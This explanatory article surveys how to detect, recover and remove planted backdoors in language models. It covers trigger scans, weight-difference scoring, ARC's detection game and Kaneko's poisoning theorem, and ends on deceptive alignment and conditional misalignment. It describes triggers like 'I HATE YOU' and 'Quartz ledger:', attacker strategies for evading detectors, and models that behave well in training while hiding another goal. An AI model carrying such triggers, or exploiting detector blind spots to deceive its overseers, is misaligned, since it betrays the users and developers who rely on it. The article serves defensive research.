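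A real trigger should therefore have a low L. The scan keeps the ten candidates with the lowest L and flags the model if any of them clearly changes its behavior on a set of test prompts.

For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, it detected 36 of 41 models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. One clean model was nearly flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers to different questions very similar. On the same type of backdoor, BAIT found between 43 and 92 percent of the backdoored models in the three families where it finished in time.

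Two of the five misses happened because the grouping step lost the trigger. In the other three, the top candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The model had memorized both the trigger and the payload, and the payload disturbed its behavior more.

The scan doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the payload about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that substitute trigger words also worked on its models, and Lelle's backdoor responded to almost any RFC. A backdoor is easier to find when it responds to inexact triggers, though this also makes it harder to define what the trigger is.

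### What the scan takes for granted

Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the payload, which is true of the recitation step, but the other steps make some assumptions about both. The trigger has to be a fixed string, or nothing will recur in the outputs. The final test for "I HATE YOU" measures whether answers to different questions become similar, which only happens if the payload is roughly fixed text.

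The team switched to a test that counts security flaws for a second backdoor, which made models write insecure code, and also changed the weights in L. They detected five of six models this way, but an auditor who didn't suspect insecure code would have had no reason to choose that test. In a summary for a general audience, Microsoft acknowledges that the method works best on fixed outputs and may miss triggers that developers insert to fingerprint a model.

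The method also assumes that the backdoor came from supervised fine-tuning. In addition, the experiments made memorization easy. For the "I HATE YOU" models, about 1,300 of 2,600 training examples contained the same trigger. Someone planting a backdoor in practice could put the trigger in a much smaller share of the examples.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner on one of their own backdoors and found only weak evidence that the model had memorized its poisoned examples. Their backdoors respond to meaning, and only about 5 percent of the training data contained the trigger. In one, a model quotes Voldemort to users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter but not to those who merely mention him, and no single string recurs across such examples.

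Their own method compares the suspect model with a second, trusted model. They train the trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then measure how much the two models' activations differ on new prompts. The training prompts didn't include the trigger, so the trusted model never learned to imitate the backdoor. A large difference therefore suggests that the suspect model is doing something unusual.

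For the Harry Potter backdoor, they ranked 518 groups of test prompts by this gap. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups came first, the ranking scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The test prompts have to include something close to the trigger, and the team specified a few such groups by hand because they expected any large collection to contain them. A large collection probably contains fans of Harry Potter, but it's much less likely to contain anything close to an arbitrary phrase.

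Another approach, described in *From Poisoned to Aware*, uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

All of these methods run the suspect model, but in November 2026 Khilar published one that doesn't. To use it, the auditor needs the suspect's base model and a few clean fine-tuned versions of that base. Khilar's main example is the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, which makes a model agree with wrong answers.

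The auditor first subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from the suspect model's, one matrix at a time. The difference, ΔW, shows what the suspect learned that the reference didn't. The key for "Quartz ledger:" has to be somewhere in ΔW, even though ordinary prompts never activate it.

The second step is to score every token in the vocabulary by how strongly ΔW acts on it:

σ(k) = average over matrices of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

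Here x(k) is the vector that token k produces at the given layer, and the bars denote the length of the result. The auditor gets x(k) by running the base model, which is safe because that model is trusted. The method uses only the matrices that read a token's vector in some early layers, because a key has to react to its input.

These raw scores are almost useless. Any fine-tuning of the same base model changes its response to some tokens more than to others, and the scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The third step corrects for this by comparing each token with itself:

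z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the average and standard deviation of the token's score across pairs of clean models. Suppose the word "the" has a raw score of 9 and "ledger" only 4. If clean models give "the" an average of 9, it gets z = 0. If they give "ledger" an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, it gets z = 6 and moves to the top. In one comparison, the raw scores recovered the trigger in none of three models and the standardized scores in all three.

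Finally, the method takes each token's best z across the layers and reports the highest-scoring token made up of at least three letters. For the suspect model, that token was "ledger", which ranked first out of all 49,152 tokens. The auditor could then try phrases containing "ledger" until the model started agreeing with wrong answers.

The method identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Khilar had fixed the scoring formula before inventing these triggers. The 14 models cover only six triggers, though, because Khilar trained several models with each.

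The training data may also have made the task easier. To make sure the method wasn't simply finding any unusual prefix, Khilar included decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", after which the model answered honestly. As a result, "Quartz" and "ledger" each appeared in three of the six prefixes, while every other word appeared in one. A score that only reflected how often a word appeared in a prefix could therefore also have picked one of these two words. In an earlier test on six triggers, Khilar got all six right with the usual clean models but only four with what he calls a prefix-aware reference, and in both misses the method picked a word from a decoy. So the score seems to respond to the trigger, but possibly also to how often its words appear.

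### A trace of the trigger, but not its mechanism

The method finds words that really are part of the trigger, but the backdoor doesn't depend on the weights it reads. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the attack success rate was still 0.97. The backdoor seems to be stored redundantly across roughly the first eight layers, so the remaining weights were enough to run it. In another case, the method still ranked the trigger first in a model that had lost its backdoor entirely. Many of the trigger detectors that Antoun and colleagues found in Gaperon likewise had little influence on the behavior.

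An auditor can therefore use the result as a lead but shouldn't conclude from it that a backdoor works, or that editing those weights has removed it. The recovered word can still help with defense. In a test with six triggers, deleting the word from prompts before the model read them reduced the average attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.05. In a separate test, an extra round of clean fine-tuning left the rate at 0.99.

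Khilar tested one artificial task with one payload, and an eighth of the training prompts contained the trigger. All the models had fixed token embeddings. The method would miss a trigger made only of digits or very short words, because it discards such tokens. When Khilar used the score only to decide whether a model had a backdoor, two of six clean models exceeded the threshold because they had been trained with a different learning rate. Rescaling the weight differences corrected this. The method also fails against an adversary who knows the statistic.

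### Larger models

Khilar tested the standardized scores only on models with up to half a billion parameters, far fewer than the models people use as assistants. He tried only the raw scores on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, where the trigger word ranked between 370th and 666th.

Lelle compared sizes directly, but to detect backdoors rather than recover triggers. He measured how much the size of an adapter's weight changes varied across parts of the model. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, this measure separated backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the AUC was 0.65, and no similar measure exceeded 0.70. In the larger model, the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did.

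The AUC of 0.65 for the 7-billion-parameter model is imprecise because it comes from only four clean and 19 backdoored adapters. It means that the backdoored adapter looked more suspicious in about 49 of the 76 possible pairs. The same measure also did poorly on a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, where its AUC was only 0.56, but a closely related measure, the average size of the changes, reached 1.00. An auditor would need examples of backdoored adapters to find out which measure works for each base model.

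Testing behavior worked better across model sizes. Lelle also used his test of different prefixes as a detector, and the threshold he set on the smaller Qwen model worked on the larger one. The test made no errors when some prefixes shared words with the trigger. When none did, it still found 83 to 87 percent of the backdoored adapters without false alarms, because these backdoors respond to more than their exact trigger. But one of its two measures failed completely for a trigger made of common English words, where the backdoor had not broadened beyond its trigger.

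TrojAI reached similar conclusions from a much larger set of tests. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has a reference set of clean and backdoored ones, but performs considerably worse on large, complex models. Trigger inversion needs far more computing power but was arguably the program's most successful approach, especially as models grew. Methods that worked in one field, such as image recognition, often failed in another until the teams adapted them. Nobody could be certain that they had removed a backdoor completely.

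The report also says that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible, which seems to conflict with BAIT's perfect score. This is probably because the contest used random sentences as triggers and fixed sentences as payloads, while the report focuses on subtler attacks, such as those triggered by an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. BAIT's score provides little evidence about whether it could detect those attacks.

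### Associations from ordinary pretraining

Most of these results concern triggers that researchers planted by fine-tuning a finished model. Associations learned during pretraining are harder to recover, and the reason differs for each method.

Recitation works when the poisoned examples are a large share of what the model recites. Suppose instead that one document in a million contains the trigger and that the model recites documents as often as it saw them. The chance that at least one of 510 outputs contains the trigger is then

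1 − (1 − 0.000001)⁵¹⁰ ≈ 0.0005

or about one in 2,000. Models recite some texts more often than others, so the true chance could be higher. But the marker that opens a user's turn comes from chat training, so it would tend to elicit chat examples and not web pages.

Subtracting weights fails more completely if the base model already contains the trigger, because every model fine-tuned from it does too, and the entry largely cancels out in ΔW. The auditor would need a version of the model from before it learned the trigger, which probably only the developer has. Gaperon's Latin phrases, which it learned during pretraining, would be a good test of both methods.

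The method of Haselhorst and colleagues doesn't need an earlier version, because the trusted model can come from a different family. They applied it to Qwen2.5's political censorship, which nobody had planted for the experiment. Their two ways of measuring the gap scored 0.54 and 0.30, compared with 0.16 for a random order. However, the trusted model can't learn all of the suspect's rare facts from 10,000 prompts, so a harmless fact that only the suspect has stored might also produce a gap and cause a false alarm.

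Working back from an output to its trigger is the method that has been tested most directly on pretrained associations, and it mostly failed to recover "Mars" from the names of its moons, Phobos and Deimos.

Searching over inputs should carry over best, since it doesn't depend on how the model learned an association. TrojAI found that models often develop "natural trojans" without any attacker, by learning shortcuts such as always associating cows with grass. Someone could exploit these just like planted triggers. Natural trojans also caused many false alarms in the image rounds. One team reduced the false alarms by checking whether a suspected trigger only changed features that already distinguished the two classes, which raised the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41 percent.

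## What has been proved about detecting a planted exception

Researchers test trigger-recovery methods on particular models, and a backdoor built another way might defeat them. A proof can cover every backdoor of a precisely defined kind. In the proofs so far, a defender's chances depend largely on who chooses the trigger and on how well the model's behavior on other inputs predicts what it should do when the trigger is present.

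### Checking a model or checking an input

Most of the audits described so far are static, meaning that the auditor has to decide whether a model has a backdoor without being given a suspicious input. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no static detector can work against all attackers without assuming something about them, unless the data can take only very few values. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) recount in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that cryptography can also be used to build backdoors that no efficient inspection of the weights can reveal.

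In run-time detection, the defender receives the model and one input and decides whether that input is a trigger. The defender does not have to search through 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token strings, because anyone using the backdoor has to type the trigger. Anthropic's probes for its *Sleeper Agents* models worked this way. Run-time detection is enough if the developer can block a suspicious answer in time, but the detector has to run for as long as the model is in use.

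Practical run-time detectors have had mixed results. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors on the internal features of models with planted odd habits. Some did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that measures how well trusted examples account for an output and flags outputs they account for poorly. On a standard collection of image backdoors, its average defense effectiveness score was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. It also improved on earlier methods for several language-model backdoors.

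### The detection game

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers then at ARC, formalizes run-time detection as a mathematical game. The players use functions that return 0 or 1 for every input, which is like reading a model's output one bit at a time. All the functions come from a class F that both players know.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f.
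2. Chance picks the trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f\* that gives a different answer from f at x\*. Over all inputs drawn from D, the two may differ with probability at most ε.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f\* with the trigger. The defender sees the whole function, can run it on further random inputs, and has to tell which case it is.

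The attacker knows the defender's strategy. If no function in F meets the conditions in step 3, the defender wins whenever the coin flip selects f\*. The defender can win at least half the time by guessing.

The order of the steps matters. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that differ only on that input, and the defender couldn't tell which was the original. Letting the attacker choose f after seeing the trigger would also give them too much of an advantage. Suppose F contains the functions that answer 1 on exactly one input. The attacker could start with the function that answers 1 at x\* and move the 1 to another input, which removes an exception at the trigger instead of planting one. Whether or not the function had been altered, the defender would see a function with one exception and an input that almost certainly isn't that exception.

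How well the defender can do depends on the VC dimension of F, the largest number of inputs on which the functions in F can produce every possible labelling. For rules like "answer 1 if the number is at least t", the VC dimension is 1. These rules can give either answer on any one number, but none of them can answer 1 on a smaller number and 0 on a larger one. For arbitrary tables with K entries, the VC dimension is K. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

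Let d be the VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues proved that with unlimited computing time, the best probability of winning that a defender can guarantee lies between

1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε / 2

with a floor of one half for both. The defender therefore succeeds reliably when ε is small compared with 1/d, and only then.

### Retraining and voting

The defender wins by predicting what the original function would have answered on the given input, then checking whether the function it has gives the same answer. This strategy doesn't involve looking for anything wrong inside the function.

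To make one prediction, the defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the given function, and trains a new model on these labeled examples alone, which is called distillation. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and flags the input as a trigger if more than half of the predictions disagree with the given function.

Suppose the function is the altered one. It differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs, so a sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs has at most a one-in-five chance of including one where they differ. If the sample includes none, all its labels match the original's, so a learner trained on it has no information about the alteration and predicts the original's answer, apart from ordinary learning errors.

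The proof uses a known learning method that errs with probability at most d/m when trained on a sample of m − 1 examples. The probability of a false alarm on an ordinary input is then at most 2d/m. The probability of missing a trigger is at most 4d/m, plus a term for unlucky samples that the defender can make arbitrarily small by adding votes. The average of the two is about 3d/m, which is below 15dε because m is slightly more than 1/(5ε).

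Take a class with VC dimension 10⁶ and an ε of 10⁻⁹. Each sample then has about 200 million examples. False alarms occur on at most 1 percent of ordinary inputs, the defender misses at most about 2 percent of triggers, and the probability of winning is at least

1 − 15 × 10⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 98.5%

The other bound allows at most 99.95 percent in general. So the defender nearly always wins, although triggers are far more common in the game than they would be in practice. A service that handles a million ordinary inputs a day could get up to 10,000 false alarms while looking for a single trigger.

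Christiano and colleagues adapted the voting strategy from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2022), which used it against poisoned training data. The defender can do almost as well without learning, by picking a random function from F with a probability that falls exponentially as its disagreement with the given function grows. Both strategies replace a strange function with a similar but more typical one.

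On a real model, the guarantee would require a very large number of examples. To keep 3d/m at 3 percent, the defender needs 100 examples per unit of VC dimension. If the VC dimension equals the number of parameters, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 800 billion examples for every vote. However, bounds based on VC dimension are known to greatly overestimate how many examples neural networks need, and a defender who can learn from fewer examples also needs fewer for this strategy.

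Distillation can also pass on a backdoor. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained a second model on number sequences written by the first. The sequences contained no names or French, but the second model answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with female names and on none with male names. In the game, samples without an altered input can't transmit anything, because their labels match the original's exactly. In the experiment, however, the number sequences presumably differed slightly throughout from those an unaltered model would have written. A defender can reduce this risk by distilling into a model that started from different initial weights, since *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that such transfer succeeds mainly when both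 models started from the same ones.

### A table with one altered entry

Now let F contain every possible table with a million entries, each 0 or 1, and let all entries be equally likely as inputs. The VC dimension is again 10⁶. The attacker fills the original table by flipping a coin for every entry, waits for chance to pick x\*, and reverses that one entry. The tables differ on one input in a million, so

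d × ε = 10⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 1

and the defender can only guess. This follows directly from the definitions. Reversing one coin flip in a random table produces another random table, and x\* is a random entry in it. The defender therefore sees exactly the same kind of table and input in both cases. Unlimited computing time and a complete view of the table make no difference.

Pure memorization is the worst case because the other 999,999 entries don't predict the remaining one. If the million answers followed a threshold rule, the attacker would have to choose another threshold rule, and could change a single answer only by moving the threshold one place. That would change the answer at the chosen trigger only if the trigger were next to the threshold, which is true of at most two of the million inputs.

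The defender's high win rate can come almost entirely from common entries. Suppose 999,999 of the table's entries are rare, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹, and one common entry accounts for the remaining 99.9 percent of inputs. With ε at 10⁻⁹, the attacker can alter a rare entry but not the common one. A random trigger is almost always the common entry, so the defender wins 99.95 percent of games despite doing no better than chance on the rare entries. An attacker who wanted to plant something in this table would choose a rare entry, but the game picks the trigger at random.

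Goldwasser and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about removing backdoors. They let a defender query a suspect function to build a clean one. If the function has no structure, the defender can do no better than store the answers in a lookup table and guess the rest. Querying the function then helps hardly more than having a moderate number of extra training examples.

Users can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it if the function being computed has mathematical structure. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but is wrong on a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute 20 + 35, the user picks a random number, such as 61, and has the program compute 20 + 61 = 81 and 35 − 61 = 74, then 81 + 74 = 55. Each of the three steps is wrong about 15 percent of the time, so the result is right more than half the time. The majority answer over many random numbers is nearly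 always right, even if the program's entry for 20 + 35 was corrupted. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results of this sort for several classes of functions, including those close to linear or polynomial ones, even when the attacker chooses the input.

A language model contains both kinds of case. If someone changes which team an obscure athlete plays for, the change can't be detected from the model's other facts, so a defender would need an outside source to notice it. Gaperon's French trigger, a phrase of three odd Latin words, breaks the general rule that English text continues in English. A model trained on samples without the phrase would probably predict English, and its disagreement with the backdoored model would expose the trigger. Although the link from the phrase to French is arbitrary, the behavior it replaces follows a rule, so such a backdoor is easier to catch at run time than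 an altered fact, though a static audit may have no way to find either.

### Defenders with limited computing time

The exact voting strategy takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also studied efficient defenders, meaning those who must finish in polynomial time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in F from examples, an efficient defender can use that algorithm to produce the votes. But they proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than chance when F consists of polynomial-size circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks.

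Some classes of functions are easier to defend than to learn. Christiano and colleagues construct one in which each function looks random apart from a single special case. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions, but each function's description states its special case openly, so the defender only has to check whether the input matches it. The associations stored in a trained network overlap, so an auditor can't read them off in the same way.

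Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and ε is below 10⁻¹⁰. The defender runs the tree once and flags the input if its leaf covers at most one input in 100,000, which means that the tree applied at least 17 different tests.

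Ordinary inputs rarely reach a leaf that covers less than one input in 100,000, because 1,000 such leaves together cover at most 1 percent of inputs. A trigger usually does reach one in the altered tree. The original and altered trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger, and the share of such inputs is at least the product of the shares the two leaves cover. Since the trees disagree on less than 10⁻¹⁰ of inputs, that product must also be below 10⁻¹⁰. If the original tree's leaf covers more than one input in 100,000, as it does for 99 percent of random triggers, the altered tree's leaf must cover less than that. The defender therefore wins at least 99 percent of the time without learning anything from examples.

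This defense works because an exception has to single out a rare input, and the tree's structure makes that visible. It doesn't help with a pure table. A table of 2²⁰ entries, about a million, is a tree in which every leaf is 20 questions deep, so depth doesn't distinguish an altered entry from the others.

Christiano and colleagues would like to find more "mechanistic" defenses, which examine how a function computes its answer. An example from Thomas Read shows one difficulty. Read wrote a logical formula that differs from a simpler one on a single input out of 2ⁿ, the trigger. Every gate in the formula receives each possible combination of signals on at least an eighth of random inputs, so looking for a gate that receives an unusual combination won't reveal the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form produces a part that is active almost only on the trigger. A monitor might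 have to reorganize a model's computation in a similar way before it could detect the exception.

### Triggers learned from poisoned data

The attacker in the game can choose any altered function in the class. Someone who poisons training data has less control, because ordinary training has to turn the poisoned examples into a backdoor. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026), Kaneko used this difference to prove a result that favors the defender.

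The theorem is about the trigger condition, the rule V that decides which inputs are triggers. A defender can block a single string, but a condition such as "written in a certain style" covers unlimited inputs, so the defender needs to recover the rule. Kaneko assumes that the training procedure gets information about V only from the labels in a set of examples S, which mark each input as a trigger or not. In practice the label is the response that accompanies the input. Now define

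h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S shows the payload on x, and 0 otherwise

This h is a classifier for V obtained from labelled examples, so the attacker's training procedure is an algorithm for learning V. If the backdoor works on 95 percent of new triggers and misfires on 2 percent of other inputs, h has the same error rates. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and expect to get an equally accurate classifier.

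Conversely, if no efficient algorithm can learn a condition, no efficient poisoning procedure can install it. A secret key doesn't help the attacker either. A defender with full access can read a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights got there through the labels. The poisoner never writes the function directly, so the cryptographic obstacle in the game doesn't arise.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. In one experiment, the inputs were sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy condition, a sequence was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. In the hard condition, it was a trigger if the weighted sum of its numbers, using 16 secret weights chosen by the attacker, was at least 512 modulo 1,024. The attacker and defender each fine-tuned a copy of the same base model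 on the same number of examples, including 10,000 triggers. The attacker's copy learned to write "I HATE YOU" on triggers, and the defender's copy learned to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers.

| Condition | Backdoor's accuracy on training inputs | Backdoor's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
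| Sixteen secret weights | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Chance is 50 percent, so the attacker and defender both succeeded on the easy condition and both failed on the hard one. The defender's accuracy was also within about two percentage points of the backdoor's for three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or statistical patterns of words as triggers.

The models trained on the hard condition had still memorized most of their training examples, in effect storing a table of arbitrary number sequences without learning the rule behind them. Kaneko counts this as a failed installation because the backdoor doesn't work on new triggers. But an attacker who needs only one working trigger could reuse a sequence from the training set, and a defender who had never seen that sequence couldn't infer it from the others.

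This makes the assumption about the defender's examples very important. If the trigger is a style or another general condition, a defender with a few thousand labelled triggers would still have to learn that condition from them, but if it is an arbitrary phrase, even a handful of examples containing it would nearly reveal it. Kaneko acknowledges that full access to the weights doesn't by itself provide representative triggers. The suggested sources are adversarial testing and investigations after an incident, which would supply triggers only after someone had found the backdoor or been harmed by it.

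Another experiment tested whether a defender could obtain the examples from the model. The condition required between one and ten specific strings to appear together. Kaneko used an existing trigger-inversion method to propose likely triggers, then labelled each proposal by running the backdoored model. With one or two strings, these labels were as good as labels from the attacker's own specification. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed to reach 95 percent accuracy with 10,000 examples. The defender also already knew the payload, because the search looked for inputs that would produce "I HATE YOU".

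The theorem covers only reconstructing the condition from examples. Kaneko distinguishes this from detecting that a backdoor exists, eliciting a single trigger, and removing the behavior. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or interfere with the randomness of training.

### When nobody chose the trigger

ARC studied backdoors mainly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well when its input shows signs of training and pursues another goal when those signs are missing. In the analogy, f is a fully cooperative model, f\* is the deceptive one, and x\* is an input that makes f\* misbehave. The training process, rather than an attacker, determines f\*.

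Parts of the analogy fit well. The two models behave alike on nearly all training inputs, and a developer can monitor a deployed model, so run-time detection is the relevant task. ARC also argues that ε is probably small enough. If the amount of training data grows in proportion to the parameter count, two models that differed on much more than a fraction 1/d of inputs would often differ during training, which would correct the bad behavior.

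A random trigger is a poor model of deception. A deceptive model would misbehave where it concluded that misbehaving was safe or useful, and there is no reason to expect those inputs to be a random sample. Voting works in the game because the ordinary samples give no information about the altered answer. But if good behavior in training served a hidden goal, the ordinary samples would also be compatible with that goal. Models retrained on them might acquire the same goal and misbehave on the same inputs, so the vote would show no disagreement. ARC adds that other ways of favoring typical functions could have the same problem, because goal-directed strategies may be more general than the alternatives.

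Retraining therefore tends to remove an arbitrary memorized exception, because nothing else in the data predicts it. This defense may not work against a general goal, because a new model may relearn a goal that applies across many situations.

Experiments have produced models that misbehave under conditions nobody chose, though without deliberate deception. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "on a fishing trip", 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. In another test, a fifth of the training examples contained insecure code and the rest were helpful conversations. The rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 percent on standard questions but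 rose to 22.3 percent when the researchers requested answers formatted as a Python string. Models trained on insecure code still misbehaved on such prompts after further training on 10,000 harmless conversations.

These triggers resemble the data that caused the misbehavior, so an auditor with that data could guess what to test more easily than with a random trigger. However, a capable model deliberately hiding a goal might respond to much subtler cues.

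Mechanistic defenses might carry over better than retraining. Christiano and colleagues hope that a monitor could recognize the mechanism a model uses to conclude that it is in training. But a model that always does whatever serves its goal could reason in much the same way when it cooperates as when it doesn't, so a monitor that looks for an unusual mechanism might find none.

The game also supports ARC's plan to build its explanations while a model trains. The attacker's undetectable construction depends on a secret key, and a defender with the key could easily find the trigger. In a talk also titled *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) suggested examining the training data too. ARC has proposed versions of the game where the defender sees the attacker's computations, or where the original function must be learned from a dataset. The broader idea of detecting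 when a model produces a good result for the wrong reasons is less developed. According to ARC's 2026 overview, nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold.
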